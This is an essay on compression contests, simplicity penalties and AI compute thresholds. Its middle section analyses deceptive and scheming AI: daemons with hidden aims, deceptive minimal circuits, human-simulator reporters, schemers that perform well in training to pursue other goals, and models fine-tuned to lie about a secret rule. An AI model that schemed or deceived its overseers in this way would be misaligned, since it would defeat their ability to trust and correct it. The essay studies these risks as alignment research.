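Idan3011 knew about this problem and tried to fix it by looking up all 1,024 tokens, and the entry's claimed score rose from 0.2722 to 0.3922. But the formula still divided by the number of times the context had occurred instead of the sum of the counts it had looked up. Another participant, AnirudhRahul, corrected the normalisation the same day and got 1.5134. The network had scored 1.1478 without the table, so adding the counts made its predictions much worse. Idan3011 closed the entry and put the corrected score at about 1.23 to 1.51.

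The claimed 0.3922 bits per byte is close to what an uninformative table could have produced. The entry weighted the table and the network equally. If the table returned a probability of 1 for every token, the mixture's probability would be at least ½, so each token would take at most one bit. At 2.4 bytes per token, that is at most 0.42 bits per byte, however bad the network is.

An organiser, valerio-oai, rejected RoyiRa's entry because the tables did not renormalise the probabilities correctly and the program used the correct token when mixing them. Maio writes in *Return to the Competition* that the organisers applied the ban retroactively on 27 March, which put Maio's own score of 0.9642 at risk. OpenAI's *Pull requests* page for the contest also listed a claimed score of 0.00000035 bits per byte from that day. A count in the thread under leon2k2k2k's report on scoring puts the test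 text at about 151 million bytes, so the claim amounts to sending all of it in 53 bits.

Using the correct token in the calculation can break Kraft's inequality even when each set of probabilities adds up to 1. One program had separate tables for tokens that continue a word and tokens that start one, and whether it used them depended on which kind the correct token was. Suppose the first table gives "ing" a probability of 0.9 and the second gives "the" 0.9. Each token gets a good score when it occurs, but the two claimed probabilities add up to 1.8. A decoder can't select the right table until it has decoded the token. A later entrant removed both tables and kept another that was valid because it depended only on earlier tokens, and that table remained in the final record.

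### Splitting a token into bytes

The scoring method that leon2k2k2k reported in April had a less obvious fault. A cluster of entries with claimed scores between 0.90 and 1.014 combined a neural network with PPM-D, an older compression method that predicts one byte at a time. The network predicts whole tokens, so the entrants converted its probabilities to byte probabilities by dividing each token's bits equally among its bytes.

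In leon2k2k2k's example, two of the three tokens are two bytes long, start with the letter a and have a probability of ¼ each. The third is the single byte b, with probability ½. Each two-byte token takes two bits, so an equal split gives each byte one bit, or a probability of ½. Summed over the two tokens, the probability that the first byte is a comes to 1, and adding the ½ for b brings the total to 1.5.

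The token " today" (with the space in front) shows how this produced an apparent gain. In one sentence of the test text, the network needed 12.8 bits for it, and an equal split assigns 2.1 bits to each of its six bytes. Nearly all the uncertainty was in t, o and d. The network gave the space a probability close to 1, and did the same for "ay" after "tod". PPM-D also predicted the space, a and y easily, so the scoring formula counted a saving of about 2 bits on each, and the total fell to 7.0 bits. With a valid conversion, adding PPM-D raised the total from 12.8 to 13.0 bits.

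Adding PPM-D also appeared to improve the overall score, from 1.083 for the network alone to 1.032. With valid probabilities, the same combination scored 1.121, which is worse than the network alone.

### Test pages in the training data

On 30 April, several entries claimed scores as low as 1.043, well ahead of the valid record of 1.0576. Their authors had prepared the data with a script that started the training set at document 10,000. The test set consisted of documents 0 to 49,999, so the models had trained on four-fifths of it. Most of the authors had inherited the setup from earlier entries, unaware of the error. The contest disqualified the entries.

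The leak seems to have helped surprisingly little, by at most about 0.015 bits per byte. The size cap and the short training time are probably part of the reason. Even compressed at the record score, the test text would take about 20 million bytes, more than the whole submission could hold.

### Which methods helped

Paudel and Sheshappanavar searched the submissions for 84 techniques and compared the average scores of those with and without each one. They did this for 1,430 submissions, then for the 429 that scored below 1.10. Positive numbers mean that submissions with the technique did better:

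| Technique | Submissions | Difference, all | Difference, below 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ rounding | 664 | 0.155 | slightly negative |
| Brotli, a compression program | 310 | 0.149 | slightly negative |
| Repeated layers | 405 | 0.079 | slightly negative |
| PPM-D mixed in byte by byte | 57 | 0.111 | about 0.03 |
| Token counts, using shorter contexts when longer ones are missing | 28 | 0.180 | 0.080 |

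The first set of differences largely reflects when people adopted each technique. Someone who used Brotli in April usually also had the improvements others had found in March. Among the stronger submissions, most of the differences disappear, including those for the two most common kinds of adaptation. Those methods may still have helped, but nearly every strong submission used them, which leaves few without them for comparison.

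Paudel and Sheshappanavar conclude that token counts improved even submissions that were already competitive. This is doubtful because OpenAI had verified only 61 of the scores, and entrants had reported most of the others. The analysis excluded scores below 0.9, which removes claims like 0.1003 but keeps scores in the range of the invalid PPM-D entries. The figure of 0.080 is also based on only about 20 submissions. According to leon2k2k2k, valid counts could add little because they mostly identify tokens that the network already predicts well.

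The verified records are more reliable evidence. In the first five days, entrants lowered the score by about 0.10, mainly by giving tokens more context during evaluation and using the saved bytes for a larger network. They needed over five more weeks to lower it by another 0.06. Their main additions during those weeks included a larger vocabulary, repeated layers and adaptation to the test text.

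## Whether a simplicity penalty would favour honest models

Some AI safety researchers would like to use a size penalty to select for honest models. Suppose people train a model on questions that they have answered correctly themselves. A model that works out the truth and reports it will match every answer, and so will a model that predicts what a person would say. The two models give different answers only on questions that people would get wrong, and the training data has none of those. Both models therefore have the same loss, and a complexity penalty would favour whichever is simpler.

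A simplicity penalty may well favour a model that imitates human answers over one that answers honestly. Both need an understanding of the world, but the honest model also needs a translation from its internal concepts into human language. The imitator only has to look up what a person would say, and its picture of the world already includes people.

### Small circuits and hidden aims

An early version of the problem concerned computation instead of program length. In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano worried about "daemons", learned programs that have their own aims and predict well only because that serves those aims, so they might stop predicting well under other conditions. He was fairly convinced that daemons are a problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that favours short programs without limiting how long they run, but he suspected that they are not a problem if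 we select only for the least computation.

He therefore asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of AND, OR and NOT gates. A program can repeat a step a million times with one short instruction, but a circuit needs new gates for every repetition, so its size reflects how much computation it does.

Christiano's intuition was that a daemon uses more gates than it needs. If part of the circuit computes whether to predict well, and the answer in training is always yes, a smaller circuit could hard-code that answer. The smaller circuit could never reach a different answer later. The intuition is hard to prove because a daemon's parts may be as thoroughly scrambled as an encrypted message. No efficient procedure could then find the smaller circuit, so a proof would have to show that it exists without giving a practical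 way to build it.

Wei Dai objected in the comments with an example from evolution. A small circuit for having many descendants would save gates by pursuing food and friends directly instead of deriving them from that goal. It would keep pursuing them even if they no longer led to descendants. Christiano agreed that this was important. His shortcut only removes a daemon that wants something good performance leads to, such as survival. When the daemon wants something that leads to good performance, as in Dai's example, there is no extra reasoning to remove. He thought such daemons were more likely but easier to deal with, since tests in a broader range of situations could reveal them.

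Evan Hubinger, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), argued that even the smallest circuit can be deceptive if it does some learning of its own:

1. Take a varied set of tasks, such as "classify this image according to this training data". Assume that the smallest circuit for all of them runs a learning algorithm and then uses the model it finds.
2. Assume that on at least one task, the learning algorithm finds a deceptive model.
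3. Combine the tasks into a single large one. The same circuit is still the smallest, so there is a task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

The penalty applies to the outer circuit, not to the models it finds, so the fastest search may return a model that is slower than others it could have found.

A commenter noticed that the proof never uses any property of deception, so it would work equally well for any other trait. The third step is nearly routine, and the argument depends on the two assumptions. Another commenter doubted the first assumption, arguing that people use machine learning because they can't write the solution down, but the smallest circuit could simply contain it. Hubinger answered that with enough tasks, storing the solutions takes more gates than learning them. If each solution takes 10,000 gates and a learning algorithm takes 10 million, learning takes fewer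 gates above 1,000 tasks. The commenter accepted that a plain lookup table would lose if the number of inputs was unlimited, but still expected a set of good specialised rules to beat general learning, though neither of them had a proof.

Christiano later called Hubinger's argument reasonably convincing. He also asked whether the preference for small circuits caused the problem or was an "innocent bystander" to whatever the inner learning algorithm did. If a safe way of searching for models performed as well as an unsafe one, developers could try to reward the circuit for using the safe one internally too.

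All of this concerns an ideal minimum of computation, which ordinary training doesn't aim to reach. A standard network performs the same number of operations on every input of a given length, whatever its weights are, so leaving a layer idle saves no computation. Christiano thought the question mattered little in its own right, because nearly all realistic training methods strongly favour simplicity, for example by sharing weights.

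### Penalising a reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a more concrete example of the choice between truth and imitation. A model predicts what a camera will show. The model's internal state may encode that somebody has tampered with the camera, even though the picture looks normal. ARC wants to train a second component, the reporter, to read that internal state and answer questions about what really happened.

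A reporter that does this faithfully is a direct translator. A human simulator answers as a person would after watching the video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) use the example of a diamond on a pedestal. If a thief takes the diamond but the video doesn't change, the direct translator answers no to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and the human simulator answers yes.

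A penalty on the reporter's length favours the direct translator only while translation is simple. The simulator needs a model of human reasoning, which has a roughly fixed size, while the translator has to connect human concepts to the predictor's. The larger the predictor, the more its concepts may differ from ours. Nothing limits how long the translation can get, so at some point it will be longer than the simulator.

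A penalty on computing time looks more promising. The simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from the video, while the translator can use conclusions the predictor has already reached. But if the predictor is very large, the translator may also take a long time to find the right conclusions. Simulating a person might get slower too, if the people who answer the training questions use more computing power as it becomes available.

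That still leaves reporters that are neither honest nor simple imitators. One such reporter could use a model of the world that is somewhat better than a person's but far smaller than the predictor. This intermediate model can catch many human mistakes, and the computation it needs doesn't depend on the predictor's size. If the person's model has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹² N, then running the intermediate model a thousand times takes on the order of 2,000N steps, while reading even a millionth of the predictor takes a million N. The reporter could therefore use little computation and match careful human answers, but still miss information that only the predictor contains.

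These counterexamples show that a penalty can fail, but they don't show that it usually will. ARC wanted a method that works in the worst case, so a plausible failure was enough to reject a proposal. A developer would need actual lengths and running times to know what will happen with a particular predictor.

The *ELK prize results* also discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because the translator, unlike the simulator, distinguishes between worlds that look the same on camera. But if variety alone is rewarded, a reporter could earn the reward by guessing wherever the training data doesn't settle the answer, since random answers are the hardest to predict.

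### Two heads and a discount

If the honest model has a longer description, a developer could change the encoding to make that description shorter. Christiano proposed a way to do this in 2021, and Hubinger analysed it in detail in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). The model gets two output heads, separate final stages that use the same representation of the world. One answers honestly and the other imitates people.

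The developer divides the model's parameters into two parts. In the intended solution, the first part contains both heads and everything about the world except people, and the second contains the model of people. The prior draws the first part at random, with shorter descriptions more likely, then draws the second part repeatedly until the heads agree. *Understanding the two-head strategy for teaching ML* (2022) gives the probability of the whole model as its ordinary probability divided by P, where P is the chance that a random second part makes the heads agree. This reduces the model's complexity penalty by log₂(1/P) bits.

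Here is an example with invented lengths:

| Part | Imitator | Honest model | Both heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| World without people | 900,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| People | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Imitating head | 500 | – | 500 |
| Honest head | – | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Discount for agreement | – | – | −8,000 |
| Total bits | 1,000,500 | 1,008,000 | 1,000,500 |

Most random models of people would have them using words in ways that make no sense, and the imitating head would then disagree with the honest one. Requiring the two heads to agree therefore specifies how people use language, which is roughly the information that the honest head contains. If only one model of people in 2^8,000 passes, the discount is 8,000 bits, exactly the length of the honest head. The penalty then favours neither head, and the method needs a further step to favour the honest one.

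The discount comes from a valid code, since second parts that fail the test get no codewords. But decoding it by trial and error would take around 2^8,000 attempts. *Understanding the two-head strategy* uses trial-and-error sampling as a stand-in for gradient descent and says the analogy is imperfect.

A long exchange under Hubinger's post was about what it means for the heads to agree. A commenter supposed that every function had only one setting of the parameters. Two heads that compute the same function would then have identical parameters, and the developer might as well train one head and copy it. In real networks, many settings give the same function, but the commenter thought this made things worse. If a random head computes a function with probability p, two random heads both compute it with probability p². In the example, the imitating head has a probability of 2^(−500) and the honest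 one 2^(−8,000). Squaring both increases the imitator's advantage from 7,500 bits to 15,000.

Hubinger replied that the heads do not have to be the same function. They receive statements about the world and would disagree about many conceivable sets of statements, giving the same answers only when the statements come from an accurate model of people. The condition therefore constrains the model of people, not the heads. This answers the objection as long as the parameters divide in the intended way. Hubinger agreed that the commenter's calculation would apply if the first part instead contained the whole model of the world and left the heads to be filled in.

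The way the parameters are divided also affects the description length. Christiano modelled the prior as a bell curve over the weights, which penalises the sum of their squares, so spreading a calculation over many weights reduces the penalty. Hubinger points out that this advantage disappears if the prior penalises the sum of absolute values. He had no satisfactory solution for priors that favour a different division.

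He also found that other models could save bits in the same way. An imitator can include a different condition, for example that its picture of the world is logically consistent. Few random pictures meet this condition, so it saves many bits. The honest model can add the same condition, but its savings may then overlap, and the original saving may no longer offset the bits needed to specify the honest head.

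The most serious problem arises because people don't know everything. If the heads had to agree on every question, the honest head could never be right where people are wrong. One version of the proposal therefore requires agreement only on questions that the modelled person would understand. A model of a person who understands nothing passes automatically. If such a model takes 200 bits to describe, random models pass with a probability of at least 2^(−200), so the discount is at most 200 bits. The honest model then loses by at least 7,800 bits. Hubinger thought this was basically fatal to that version, though he hoped that developers could find a short definition of basic facts about the world and require agreement on those.

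Another objection in the comments is that many questions don't have a single honest answer. There are countless true things to say about how to design a chair, and choosing the most useful ones requires knowing what the person asking cares about. An honest head that chooses well may have to contain much of the imitator.

### Models that scheme

The same trade-off comes up for models that have aims of their own. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether training would produce schemers, which perform well in training as a means to some goal beyond it. The argument that simplicity favours schemers is that almost any goal could give a model a reason to perform well, so a schemer can have whichever goal is shortest to describe, while an honest model needs one particular goal. The argument against is that a schemer has to use computation to work out why it should perform well and to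 check whether that reason still holds.

*Distillation of "How Likely is Deceptive Alignment?"*, a summary of Hubinger's 2022 argument, concludes that deceptive models are simpler but slower. It also says that penalising computation is unlikely to help, because models trained that way would perform too poorly to compete. It describes these claims as somewhat speculative.

Carlsmith leans the other way and gives a rough estimate. Suppose a network can carry out about 10,000 steps in sequence on each input, and deciding to do well in training takes at least ten of them, or 0.1% of the computation. Suppose also that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a million parameters out of a trillion, or 0.0001%. For the saving in parameters to cancel the extra computation, a percentage point of parameters would have to matter a thousand times as much as a percentage point of computation.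 He calls the calculation "very initial and hazy", and notes that it may not apply to a model that can reason in parallel or remember its earlier conclusions. Both effects could be too small to affect training.

Specifying a goal may take far fewer than a million parameters. A capable model already has concepts for honesty, approval and reward, because understanding text requires them, so its goal only has to point to them. If the model has a million concepts, pointing to one takes about 20 bits, and a goal that combines three would take about 60.

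How much those 40 bits matter depends on whether the argument is about program length or training. Under a prior that halves a program's probability for every extra bit, they make the shorter goal about a trillion times as likely as the longer one. But 40 bits is only the size of two and a half weights in a network that has a trillion 16-bit weights. The difference is also small enough that a change of programming language could make the other goal the shorter one.

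The claim that schemers are short but slow, while honest models are longer but faster, is also doubtful. A program can run for a long time by repeating a few lines, but a network without loops has to store each step of its reasoning in its weights. Carlsmith notes that a schemer's extra reasoning may therefore add to its complexity as well as its running time. He also suggests that a schemer's conclusion, "do well in training", might become fixed in the weights and that training might then remove the goal behind it, which would be Christiano's shortcut happening in an ordinary network.

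### Counting the possibilities

The argument Carlsmith takes most seriously is that there are many ways to be a schemer that performs well, so without further evidence we should give the possibility of scheming substantial weight. This argument doesn't depend on description length, and he regards it more as a reason for agnosticism than as a prediction.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected this kind of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They pointed out that a similar count would predict that neural networks never generalise. Ten new yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, only one of which is entirely right. A network that matched its training data but was equally likely to give any of these sets would get half the questions right on average. Trained networks often do far better, so training must favour some functions that fit the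 data over others.

This refutes a counting argument that gives every function the same weight, but not one that gives shorter programs more weight, since that version would also predict that networks generalise. Suppose each extra bit halves a program's weight, an honest program takes 1,000 bits, and 2²⁰ schemers (about a million) take 1,015 bits each. Each schemer is less likely than the honest program, but together they are 32 times as likely. Drawing a program at random in proportion to these weights will therefore almost always produce a schemer, while picking the shortest program will produce the honest one. A strict penalty on length would be safe here even though the count favours schemers, but nobody knows which of the two methods ordinary training resembles more.

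### What experiments add

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 address separate steps of these arguments. Marty and colleagues used code lengths to predict switches between cues, which suggests that program length can be informative about real training. But in the parity experiment of Shaw and colleagues, training missed a far shorter solution, so even if a developer explicitly penalises length, an argument about the shortest model may not apply to the model they get.

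Vergara-Browne and colleagues adapted pretrained models with very short programs, which gives some indirect support to the claim that pointing to an existing concept takes only a short description. A short description can evidently select a behaviour that a model already contains. But people supplied these descriptions from outside the model, so we can't infer from them which goals training would put into the weights.

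In 2025, Anthropic published tests of ways to make dishonest models honest on its Alignment Science Blog. In three of the test settings, it had fine-tuned the model to be deceptive, for example by training it to follow a secret rule and lie about the rule when asked. The best interventions trained the model further on general honesty, using data unrelated to the tests. The honesty carried over to unrelated situations, which is encouraging and fits the idea that a model has a general concept of honesty that training can draw on. But these interventions changed the training data and not the penalty. Anthropic had also deliberately trained the lying in those three settings, so we can't tell from them whether a preference for simplicity would have produced lying.

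## What AI laws count when they set a size threshold

Legislators in the European Union and several US states have attached legal duties to AI models above a certain size. They mostly measure size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals.

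### Why legislators use size

A developer can work out training compute before training a model, from its planned size and the amount of training text. A law about dangerous models would ideally measure danger itself, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, trace the use of compute in thresholds to scaling laws, the observation that models perform predictably better as developers increase compute, data and parameters. They call compute thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise".

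California wrote similar reasons into its statute, SB 53 (available in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Every year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. The legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though it acknowledged that their models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future.

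Large training runs are also hard to hide. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that they need physical infrastructure that uses a lot of power. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes 10,000 chips 26 days.

California had earlier considered a definition based more on capability. Pistillo and Villalobos quote a May 2024 draft of another bill, SB 1047, that would have covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations on common benchmarks. This threshold would have changed as training methods improved, but developers would have had to predict benchmark results to know whether the law applied to them. The final bill used fixed numbers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, writing that a key question was whether to regulate based on cost and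 number of computations or on a system's actual risks.

### Estimating training compute

For a dense model, one that uses every parameter for every token, a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per weight for each token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more operations. The estimate leaves out the operations that compare tokens with each other, which matter mainly when the model reads very long texts at once.

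A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is just below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, which the same model would reach at about 16.7 trillion tokens. It would need 167 trillion tokens to reach the American states' threshold of 10²⁶. A model with half the parameters and twice the tokens uses the same training compute, so a model's size can't be determined from its training compute alone.

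For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula uses the active parameters, and for a looped model it counts a shared layer once per pass.

The estimate can also differ from the number of operations the hardware performs. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. Recalculating all of them adds about two operations per weight per token, which raises the example's total from 9 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵. That puts it above the European threshold, although the training data and finished weights can be identical. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which contains the threshold, does not specify whether repeated calculations count.

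The European and American thresholds also don't distinguish between high-precision and low-precision arithmetic. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers counts as one operation, the same as multiplying two 32-bit numbers. The state laws count "integer or floating-point operations", while Article 51 mentions only floating-point ones.

### The thresholds

The table covers the EU's rules and three state laws. The text of Article 51 is the consolidated version of 27 July 2026, and the state laws are as enacted.

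| Rule | Quantity and threshold | What counts towards it | Revenue condition | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Cumulative training compute | None | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, with extra duties |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Parameters, data, compute and other criteria, with no set number of parameters | Left to the Commission's judgement | None | The Commission can designate a model for the same duties |
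| Commission guidelines, 2025 | At least 10²³ FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, images or video | Training compute | None | Indication that a model is general-purpose |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Extra duties above $500 million | Transparency and incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | As in California | As in California | Similar reports, plus a filing requirement |
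| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations | As in California | As in California | Similar reports and filing, plus annual audits from 2028 |

None of the three state definitions mentions the training of a teacher model whose outputs a developer used for distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos find the AI Act unclear on whether this training counts when the teacher is below the threshold.

### The European rules

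The AI Act places some duties on developers of all general-purpose models and more on developers of models with "systemic risk". The second group has to evaluate its models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the 10²⁵ threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing at the time. By the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to have crossed it, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, while no known model had crossed 10²⁶.

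A model can also enter the upper tier without crossing the threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs there if technical evaluations show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission bases that decision on the criteria in Annex XIII. The copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the number of parameters first, followed by the quality or size of the data set, training compute, and the kinds of input and output. This is the only rule in the table that uses a parameter count. The criterion is worded "the number of parameters of the model" and doesn't distinguish total from active parameters.

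The threshold for counting as general-purpose is a hundred times lower. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission considers whether a model took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, can generate language, images or video, and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A weather forecasting model is likely to fall outside the definition even if it meets the compute threshold, because its task is so narrow, and a model below 10²³ can qualify if it is general enough.

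Fairly small models can reach 10²³ FLOP. SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters and was trained on over 2,600 tokens per parameter, so by the formula its training took at least 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model may become the provider of a new model, with the duties that brings. The July 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold would be 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Most fine-tuning uses well below a third. Pistillo and Villalobos examined three families of fine-tuned models and found that fine-tuning took less than 10% of the original training compute.

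### The state laws

The three state laws define a frontier model in nearly the same way. It must have been trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, and it must be a foundation model, meaning that it was trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that all three also impose heavier duties on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

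Later training counts towards the total. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. This avoids an ambiguity in Executive Order 14110, the 2023 federal order that required developers to report models above the same threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether that order counted fine-tuning. The federal government revoked the order in January 2025.

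The laws are less clear about a company that fine-tunes another company's model. Suppose a start-up takes an open model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and adds 10²² of its own. The fine-tuned model probably counts as a frontier model, because the original training is included. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. The start-up has used only a tiny fraction of that, so it doesn't seem to be a frontier developer. Illinois has a shorter definition that probably leads to the same result.

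In California, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Large frontier developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

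The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. It also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a share of the costs of administering the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) say the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

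Illinois uses the same 72-hour deadline and maximum penalties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement from January 2027. From January 2028, they must have a risk framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law's transparency and risk management requirements.

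The revenue condition has little to do with the model. A company with large investments but little revenue can train a model far above 10²⁶ operations and still avoid the heavier duties. In New York and Illinois, the penalties for failing to publish documents or report incidents apply only to large frontier developers, so this company would have some duties but not face those penalties. A large company can't stay below the revenue threshold by training its models in a small subsidiary, because the revenue of all affiliated companies counts.

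### Numbers that changed during drafting

According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators raised the state's revenue condition from $100 million to $500 million to address opposition. They also excluded all foundation models below the compute threshold and removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

The New York State Senate's original *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, calculated from average cloud prices when training began. The act also covered some models distilled from a frontier model. The governor signed this version in December 2025, but had negotiated a replacement that dropped both the cost condition and the coverage of distilled models.

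Whether a model meets a threshold in dollars depends on the price of hardware. On chips that carry out 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $139 million, which would have met the original cost condition. If the price fell to $1, the same run would cost $69 million and the model would no longer be covered.

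A threshold set at a fixed number of operations has the opposite weakness. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold that covers only the largest models today may soon cover many more. Ansari also cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ operations and review it regularly.

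The AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold, for example if algorithms or hardware become more efficient. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to adopt. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered.

### Triggers, presumptions and caps

A law can use a size threshold in three ways. The state laws use it as a trigger, imposing duties on developers only for models above the threshold. The AI Act uses it as a rebuttable presumption. Under Article 52, the developer of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model exceptionally does not pose systemic risks, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The third use would be a hard cap, which would prohibit models above a certain size.

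These uses give developers different incentives. The penalty of λ per unit of complexity in the first section grows with every extra unit. A trigger imposes no duties up to the threshold and all of them above it. Training with 10²⁷ operations leads to the same legal duties as training with 1.1 × 10²⁶, so a developer well above the threshold gains nothing by using slightly less compute, while one at 1.1 × 10²⁶ can avoid all the duties by using a tenth less.

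A presumption weakens this incentive, because the Commission can still designate a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer would give up some training compute without any guarantee of avoiding the duties. Staying below the threshold still has some value, though, because the presumption applies automatically, while designation requires a decision by the Commission.

None of the rules in the table is a hard cap. The closest is the ban in New York and Illinois on operating a frontier model without a disclosure statement, but a developer who has filed one can train a model of any size. Ansari describes a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues for chips that would stop automatically after a set number of operations, but thinks such on-chip metering needs further research and development.

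The size limit in Parameter Golf was a true cap, and the organisers could check it by measuring the files. A regulator can't determine training compute from a file of weights, and repeating a run of 10²⁶ operations to check the reported figure would be far too expensive. Ansari finds that the EU, the UK and the former US federal rules all relied on figures reported by developers and had no independent technical way to check them. Cloud companies' billing records can help, but they don't cover a developer's own data centres.

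### Compute, parameters and bits

Neither training compute nor a parameter count is a description length. Compute measures the process that produced a model, while the parameter count measures the form in which a developer wrote it down. They can move independently of each other and of the size of the weight file:

| Change | Parameters | Training compute | Weight file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding finished 16-bit weights to 4 bits | Same | Nearly the same | A quarter |
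| Training on twice as much text | Same | Double | Same |
| Running every layer four times instead of once | Same | About four times | Same |
| Adding experts without using more per token | Higher | Nearly the same | Larger |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | Same | About a third more | Same |

In the extreme case, a developer could set the size of every training update to zero. The run could use 10²⁶ operations and leave the weights unchanged, so a short program with the random seed would still describe them completely. The model would be useless, but its training compute would match a frontier model's. Two identical weight files can also result from different amounts of training compute.

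Even on Levin's measure, which includes running time, the tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds adds only about 3 bits.

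## How similar capability arises below a threshold, and the proposed repairs

A threshold on training compute separates capable models from weaker ones only if less compute means less ability. That is usually true when developers use the same methods, but it can fail when they find better methods, build on an existing model or use more computation for each answer.

### Copies that leave training compute unchanged

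Merging duplicate units reduces a model's parameter count, and lossless compression shrinks its weight file. Both produce a functionally equivalent model and can help it meet a cap on parameters or file size. Neither brings it below the European or American compute thresholds, because the smaller copy comes from the same training run.

Quantisation gives a nearly equivalent model whose outputs differ slightly from the original's. Going from 16 bits per weight to about 4 shrinks the file of Qwen3.8-27B from 54 gigabytes to roughly 14. How much ability the model loses depends on the method and the task. Coarse rounding can do considerable damage, as it did to stored facts in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

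A quantised copy has the same training history as the original, so it stays on the same side of the threshold, but more people can run it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists compression onto consumer hardware among the ways capability has moved beyond rules that focus on training. A cloud company's records don't cover a model on a home computer.

The other methods produce a different model or use the same model differently. Theorems about functionally equivalent networks don't apply to these cases, because the two systems only need similar scores on some tests and may behave differently on everything else.

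### Better methods and longer training

*Algorithmic progress in language models* uses over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly the compute required for a given performance fell. It estimates that the requirement halved about every 8 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. At 8 months, it falls tenfold in a little over two years, so performance that needed 10²⁶ operations would then need 10²⁵. Across the confidence interval, the same fall takes from 7 months to 6 years. The paper measures performance at predicting ordinary text, which is quite different from the abilities that worry legislators.

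Scores in Parameter Golf kept improving in 2026 under fixed limits on file size and training time, though part of the gain came from extra computation during evaluation.

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) tracked models with at most 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard. In two years, the average of the best daily scores rose from 38.59% to 77.15%. Hooker also points out that Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion.

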